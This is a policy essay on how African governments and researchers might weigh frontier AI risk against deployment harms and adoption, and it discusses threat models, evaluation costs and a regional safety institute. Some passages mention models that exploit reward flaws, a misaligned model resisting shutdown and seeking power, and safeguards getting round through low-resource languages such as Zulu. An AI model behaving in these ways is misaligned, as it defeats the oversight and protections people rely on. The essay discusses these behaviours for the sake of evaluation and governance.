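| Country | GDP | A $200 billion loss as a share of GDP | 5% of GDP |
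|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | $130 billion | about 150% | $6.5 billion |
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | about 6% | $180 billion |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | about 24,000% | about $41 million |

Britain could cover most of a $200 billion loss from its foreign reserves and borrow the rest. Kenya has reserves of about $10 billion and would probably need a decades-long international bailout for the same loss. A developer that looks only for losses in the hundreds of billions could therefore overlook an event that ruined Kenya.

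The proposed 5% rule is still not especially strict. California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at $1 billion in damage, less than a sixth of Kenya's threshold under the 5% rule. The 5% rule is stricter than California's only for countries with a GDP below $20 billion. It also treats each country separately, so if a failed payment system cost ten countries 4% of GDP each, none would reach the threshold. The African Union would have good reason to add a regional measure.

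### From a risk to a threat model

Before testing anything, researchers need a threat model, a step-by-step account of how the harm could happen. Ireri and colleagues adapt several established methods to African conditions:

- Reference class forecasting starts from what happened in similar past events, such as infrastructure failures or outbreaks of mass violence, and adjusts for what is new about AI. It needs little more than desk research, so it suits organisations with small budgets. It works poorly when records are scarce or the technology has no close precedent.
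- Structured expert elicitation asks specialists for probabilities and gives more weight to those who do well on questions with known answers. Where few people know both AI and local conditions, AI specialists can estimate what a model will be able to do, and African health or conflict specialists can estimate the consequences.
- Scenario planning tests whether a policy would still work in several possible futures. Researchers can do it in community workshops without an internet connection, and can include people whom AI affects only indirectly.
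- System-theoretic process analysis treats an accident as a failure of control. Researchers map how the AI system, its operators, its sensors and its regulators influence one another, then look for ways that control could break down, such as a power cut that disables an early warning system. It suits countries with weak state capacity, but takes time and detailed knowledge of the system.
- Hybrid threat modelling combines several methods. Ireri and colleagues recommend it for places in conflict, where a model's effects depend on local grievances, armed groups and trust in the security forces.

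A small team would probably begin with forecasting and scenarios, which need fewer resources, then study only the most serious risks in depth. Ireri and colleagues accept that both methods can be done "without scientific rigor", which is a good reason not to base a major decision on them alone. They also acknowledge that the framework, which is built around existing dangers that AI makes worse, has no procedure for entirely new ones.

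### Is misalignment different in Africa?

Misalignment, in which a model fails to do what people intended, needs separate treatment because the danger comes from the model itself. Ireri and colleagues conclude that Africa is unlikely to produce distinct forms of misalignment.

Ireri and colleagues consider each part of training in turn. The mathematics is the same everywhere, so a model that learns to exploit a flaw in its reward will do so as readily in Lagos as in London. Developers in Africa also use the same basic model designs as those elsewhere. Training data differ between regions, but Ireri and colleagues regard African data as part of one broad range of human behaviour. On this view, unfamiliar conditions reveal faults that a model already had. Testing a model in a little-used language might show, for example, that it had learned to refuse dangerous requests only in the languages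 most common in its training data.

The argument is weakest on data, because even if African and Western data overlap, a model trained mostly on one could still fail in ways that a model trained on the other would not. But the conclusion is plausible, and it is convenient for researchers because someone in Nairobi who cares most about misalignment can work on the same questions as a researcher in London, without having to find an African version of the problem.

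### Running evaluations on a small budget

Testing a commercial model may cost less than Ireri and colleagues suggest. They put the price of leading models in early 2026 at $10 or more per million output tokens (the units of text developers charge for), and estimate that a project using 50 million tokens could cost $6,000 a month. At $10 per million, 50 million tokens cost $500, so $6,000 would pay for a year of use at 50 million tokens a month. Input tokens, failed runs and additional models would raise the bill, but a basic project could still cost much less than a fellow's stipend.

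Buying hardware is more expensive. A cluster for the largest open models costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more, and a machine for a mid-sized model costs $4,500 to $9,000. Most small teams would do better to pay for access until they know how much testing they will do.

Ireri and colleagues recommend free tools such as Inspect, which Britain's AI Security Institute built to run repeatable evaluations. A team can use a small model for routine cases and send only the difficult ones to an expensive model. It can also compress an open model to run on cheaper hardware, though the compressed version may not behave exactly like the one people use. Several organisations could share a computing cluster. Frontier developers also offer grants of computing time, but these raise the same doubts about independence as Google's and Meta's commissions at the Global Center.

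Local data may be harder to obtain than computing time. Researchers may have to collect health or infrastructure records themselves, and by the time they finish, a government may already be using the model they want to test. A quick test with imperfect data can therefore be more useful than a thorough one completed too late to inform the government's decision.

The ILINA Program's 2026 fellows may provide some of the missing results. The program invited them to design and run evaluations of how people could misuse AI for manipulation, biological and chemical attacks, surveillance or censorship, or in sectors such as healthcare. The project period ended in November 2026.

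## How much weight frontier safety should get: the arguments

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo argues that a model can pass every frontier safety evaluation and still do harm once people use it. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She accepts that frontier models pose real dangers, but thinks the international safety agenda concentrates on model risk and neglects deployment risk, which already threatens the livelihoods of millions of people.

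### Deployment harms first

Orembo's examples are a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of finance, a digital identity scheme that people cannot realistically refuse, a welfare system with no way to appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested.

Her explanation is that most safety rules work only if other institutions do. If a European lender publishes figures showing that its software rejects too many good customers, journalists may report them, a regulator may investigate and customers may sue. In a country where the regulator has no budget and informal workers have no payslips to prove their income, the lender could publish the same figures and carry on as before.

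Orembo cites in support the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which presented a preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026. By her account, the panel found that AI risks fall disproportionately on poorer countries and that AI systems are least predictable in places with few resources. It also highlighted translations that turned antibiotics into insecticides. Such an error could kill a patient, and an evaluator testing whether a model would help make a weapon would never notice it.

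Her argument conflicts with the definition of severe AI risk that Ireri and colleagues use, which counts a harm only if it is sudden and would not have happened without frontier AI. Harm from credit scoring usually meets neither condition, because lenders can do the scoring with much simpler software and the exclusion builds up over years. The translation error might involve a frontier model, but if it killed a few people each month, the harm would not be sudden enough to qualify.

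Ireri and colleagues suggest calling slow harms a "societal impact" of AI and point out that researchers need different methods to study them, which is a fair reason to leave them out of a set of evaluations. They also assume that societies can manage slow harm more easily, but Orembo has the better argument on this point. Slow harm is easier to manage only if somebody records it and has the power to stop it, and Ireri and colleagues themselves treat weak state capacity as common in Africa. Their definition is useful for choosing what to test, but a ministry should not use it to divide a budget.

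The best reply to Orembo is that governments can reverse many deployment harms but cannot undo an epidemic that someone started with a model's help. A ministry can suspend a faulty welfare system and repay the people who lost money because of it, although some will have suffered badly in the meantime.

### Why frontier risk is Africa's concern too

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that poorer countries have more to lose from frontier AI than the countries that build it. Writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, they consider systems that match or surpass people at economically valuable tasks, which they expected within five to ten years. They describe six risks:

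- Lost income. Companies in rich countries may automate the telemarketing and IT work they now send abroad, and later some manual work too.
- Deadlier wars. AI could make armed conflict larger, more frequent and more severe, and Africa had around 31 conflicts involving states in 2020.
- Lasting authoritarian rule. Weak or corrupt courts would give citizens little protection against AI surveillance and censorship.
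- Manipulation. Surveys find more trust in AI in developing countries, and future systems may know a great deal about each user.
- Cultural subordination. Developers train models mostly on Western data and then adjust them to the judgments of people who often share Western values.
- Misalignment. A model with goals that people did not intend might resist shutdown and seek power, which could end in mass death or even human extinction.

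Of the six risks, only misalignment is a loss of control over the model itself. The other five depend heavily on what employers, armies, governments and companies do with AI, so Orembo could reasonably call several of them deployment risks. The two sides therefore disagree less than their different terms make it seem, and mainly over how much effort to spend now on harms that have not yet happened.

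Some model risks are already visible in Africa. Wiaterek and colleagues note that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave advice on committing terrorism when users asked in Zulu, and that people can more easily get around a model's safeguards in languages with little training data. Newer models may do better, but somebody has to test them in those languages. Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI, a health technology company, prompted an AI agent without safeguards to design toxic substances. He said in a webinar, which Research ICT Africa wrote up, that the results showed serious potential for misuse. Designing a toxin on a computer is much easier than making one, so the experiment is a warning about capability and does not show how likely an attack is.

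### Whether African governments can influence developers

A government can be vulnerable to a risk without having any power over it. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues admit that domestic rules may achieve little against highly capable AI. People can reach a blocked model through a virtual private network, and the data centres that run it are probably abroad. In 2024, Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in a poorer country that had investigated how anyone was using AI.

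They recommend expert groups on highly capable AI, national and regional policies specifically on it, and coalitions to pressure developers and Western governments. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) had already considered whether poorer countries can shape the governance of catastrophic AI risk.

The United Nations provides the best evidence that they can. Zambia and Sweden led the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024. The compact provided for both the scientific panel and a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 (Research ICT Africa, *AI Futures*, 2026). *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* (Orwongo, 2026) reports that Kenya led states at the UN Environment Assembly to adopt a resolution on AI governance in December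 2025.

The dialogue was less encouraging. Its safety session dealt with making national frameworks compatible, so delegates spent little time on what safety should cover. A Pakistani delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards, and a South African asked for frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Orembo thought the dialogue was successful overall but found that it had limited capacity and too many competing agendas. She mentions no new commitment from a developer.

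African governments have very little influence over how companies train frontier models, some over international institutions, and more over what happens at home. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws, which a regulator could already use against a harmful system. A government can also set conditions when a developer wants something from it, such as access to public clinics.

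This may help explain why the ILINA Program's research topics have become more practical. Three of the six suggestions in its 2025 list of governance topics mentioned existential risk, and one was about how poorer countries could steer AI development. The 2026 list does not use the word "existential".

ILINA has probably changed its audience more than its aims. It still wants African policy to serve "AI safety objectives", and its work on threat models still focuses on harms that would not occur without frontier AI. A health ministry is more likely to act on a test result from its own clinics than on a general warning about extinction. The risk for ILINA is that its fellows become useful to ministries but stop working on the dangers that brought them into the field.

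### Adoption and capacity first

Many African governments put adoption ahead of both kinds of risk. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 official statements and the AI strategies or frameworks of 13 African countries and the African Union. They rated all 13 countries' documents high for emphasis on development, and six of them low on safety.

Leaders can also sound less cautious than their governments' strategies. Iluobe and Selvan rated Ethiopia's strategy medium to high on safety but the country's public statements low. Abiy Ahmed, the prime minister and the African Union's champion for AI, has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." The ratings are the researchers' judgments, so small differences between countries mean little.

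Critics sometimes underrate the case for adoption. Where a clinic has no doctor, delaying a useful diagnostic tool by a year can lead to deaths, just as a faulty tool can. A country also needs engineers, electricity and computing power before it can test anyone's AI. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* puts Africa's share of the world's data centre capacity at less than 1%, although the continent has 18% of the world's people. On this view, serious safety work later depends on spending on capacity now.

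Some people go further and treat safety as a luxury, to be addressed once a country has met its basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan give two replies. The first is that disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already arrived, so waiting does harm. That is true, but it does not support their main complaint, which is that governments ignore longer-term dangers such as concentrated power and misaligned systems. A minister could accept the point about disinformation and still postpone action on those dangers.

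Their other reply is that the choice between safety and growth is partly artificial, because technology companies help decide which issues governments treat as urgent. They add that early decisions are hard to reverse. This timing argument is the most persuasive, because a ministry that builds its health records around one supplier's model will find it expensive to leave, even if it later learns that the model is unsafe.

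Open models, which developers release for others to run and modify, seem to offer a way around that problem. African researchers can inspect them, adapt them to local languages and run them without asking permission each time. They can also be cheap. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, cost about 3% as much to run as comparable closed models when it came out in January 2025.

According to an essay from Brookings, an American think tank, open models still leave Africans dependent on developers, who decide what to release and to whom. OpenAI and the French company Mistral have become less open. Sienka Dounia, an ILINA researcher, said he met scepticism when he asked for access to models. In a survey of African data scientists, 95% had no access to specialised AI chips except through free online services. Sub-Saharan countries average 87 power cuts a year.

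The warning about dependence is right about future models but less so about existing ones, since a developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. Hardware is a serious obstacle to retraining a model but much less of one to evaluating it. The essay's most useful suggestion is that African researchers specialise in work that developers need but do badly, such as testing in African languages, and use that expertise to bargain for access.

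### An agenda for both camps

In August 2025, Segun and colleagues tried to bring these positions together. Their 25 authors include Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance and Cecil Abungu of ILINA. They define AI safety as covering the security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks of frontier AI. In practice they go wider still, discussing police facial recognition in Uganda, electronic waste in Ghana and the water that data centres use. They make five proposals:

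- A human-rights-based approach, with legal safeguards and a say for the communities that AI affects.
- An African AI safety institute.
- Public education about AI, from schoolchildren to policymakers.
- An early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation campaigns, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
- An annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years. It would publish a yearly report on risks and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of member states.

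The breadth of the proposals lets people with different fears sign the same document. But Segun and colleagues do not rank the proposals or estimate their costs, so a government that could afford only one would have to guess which to choose.

Their choice of detail still suggests a priority. The early warning system is for disinformation, and the rights proposal is for people AI is likely to harm economically and socially. Loss of control appears in a heading, but the text under it covers drones, armed groups and military contractors. A specialist in misalignment would find little work outside the proposed institute, which would seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.

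The language tests are the best part of the compromise. The same team of Zulu speakers could check whether a model gives dangerous advice and whether it translates a prescription correctly, which would give both camps evidence they lack. Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, another author, told the webinar that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some". Testing models in neglected languages is a practical way to act on that concern.

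### A regional safety institute

Orembo also wants a regional institute, working through the African Union, because 54 countries cannot each build their own. Wiaterek and colleagues prefer a permanent task force, which they think the Africa AI Council could set up sooner. These proposals would need different staff. Orembo's institute would test how imported systems behave in African conditions, while Segun and colleagues also want theirs to test models that Africans build. An institute with ten employees could not do all of this well.

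Kenya already has a place in the international system. In November 2024 it became the only African founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Segun and colleagues note that every other member had set up its own institute. The members have since renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK government now coordinates it. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) still lists Kenya among its ten members.

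The new name reflects a narrower focus on measuring AI systems, and a member with few evaluators may struggle to contribute. Kenya's Communications Authority has a regulatory sandbox for new AI applications, but Orembo says the country still needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier models. Kenya has no dedicated AI law, and most of its AI research money comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026).

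Kenya's envoy, Philip Thigo, also seems to have interests beyond the network's work. At a February 2026 roundtable summarised in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), he said that bad outcomes for Africa would include dependence on foreign systems and the extraction of African data. Those concerns are reasonable, but a network devoted to evaluation methods is unlikely to resolve them.

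A regional institute would face the same difficulties on a larger scale. Neither Orembo nor Segun and colleagues estimate its cost. Existing safety institutes often rely on voluntary agreements with developers to see models before release, and an African institute would have less to offer in return than one in London or Washington. It could start by examining models already on the market, because it would need no special permission and these are the models African hospitals and ministries will use.

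No such institute appears to have opened by late 2026. The hub at the University of Cape Town is the nearest equivalent. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*), but its remit is AI in general. Eswatini has launched a standards centre to help businesses adopt AI responsibly and rely less on outside assessments (Omelo, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*). Either could become a partner for a regional institute, and both are worth watching for jobs.

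### One year, or one post

The disagreement matters most to people who can afford to do only one thing.

| Priority | A researcher with one year | A ministry with one post |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment harms | Follow one system already in use, and record whom it rejects and whether they can appeal | An inspector who can suspend harmful systems in public services |
| Frontier risk | Test a leading model for dangerous advice in African languages, or study misalignment | An adviser on frontier models who builds coalitions with other governments |
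| Adoption and capacity | Measure whether an AI tool improves results in clinics or schools | A buyer who negotiates price, data rights and the right to change supplier |
| The joint agenda | Build a language test that covers both medical errors and dangerous requests | A coordinator for shared testing with neighbouring countries |

Most ministries should probably hire the buyer and make safety part of the job. A contract can require the developer to hand over its evaluation results, pay for a local trial and let the ministry switch the system off. These terms would reduce deployment risk and give the government some information about model risk, and they don't require a new law or institute. Kenya is an exception, because it already belongs to the international network and needs someone with the technical skill to take part.

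A researcher's choice depends more on training. A lawyer could learn a good deal in a year by following appeals against one welfare or credit system. Someone with strong technical skills who thinks misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe soon should work on that problem directly, though little of the work will be specific to Africa. A researcher who is undecided and speaks a language that developers rarely test could start with the language test, since either side could use the results.
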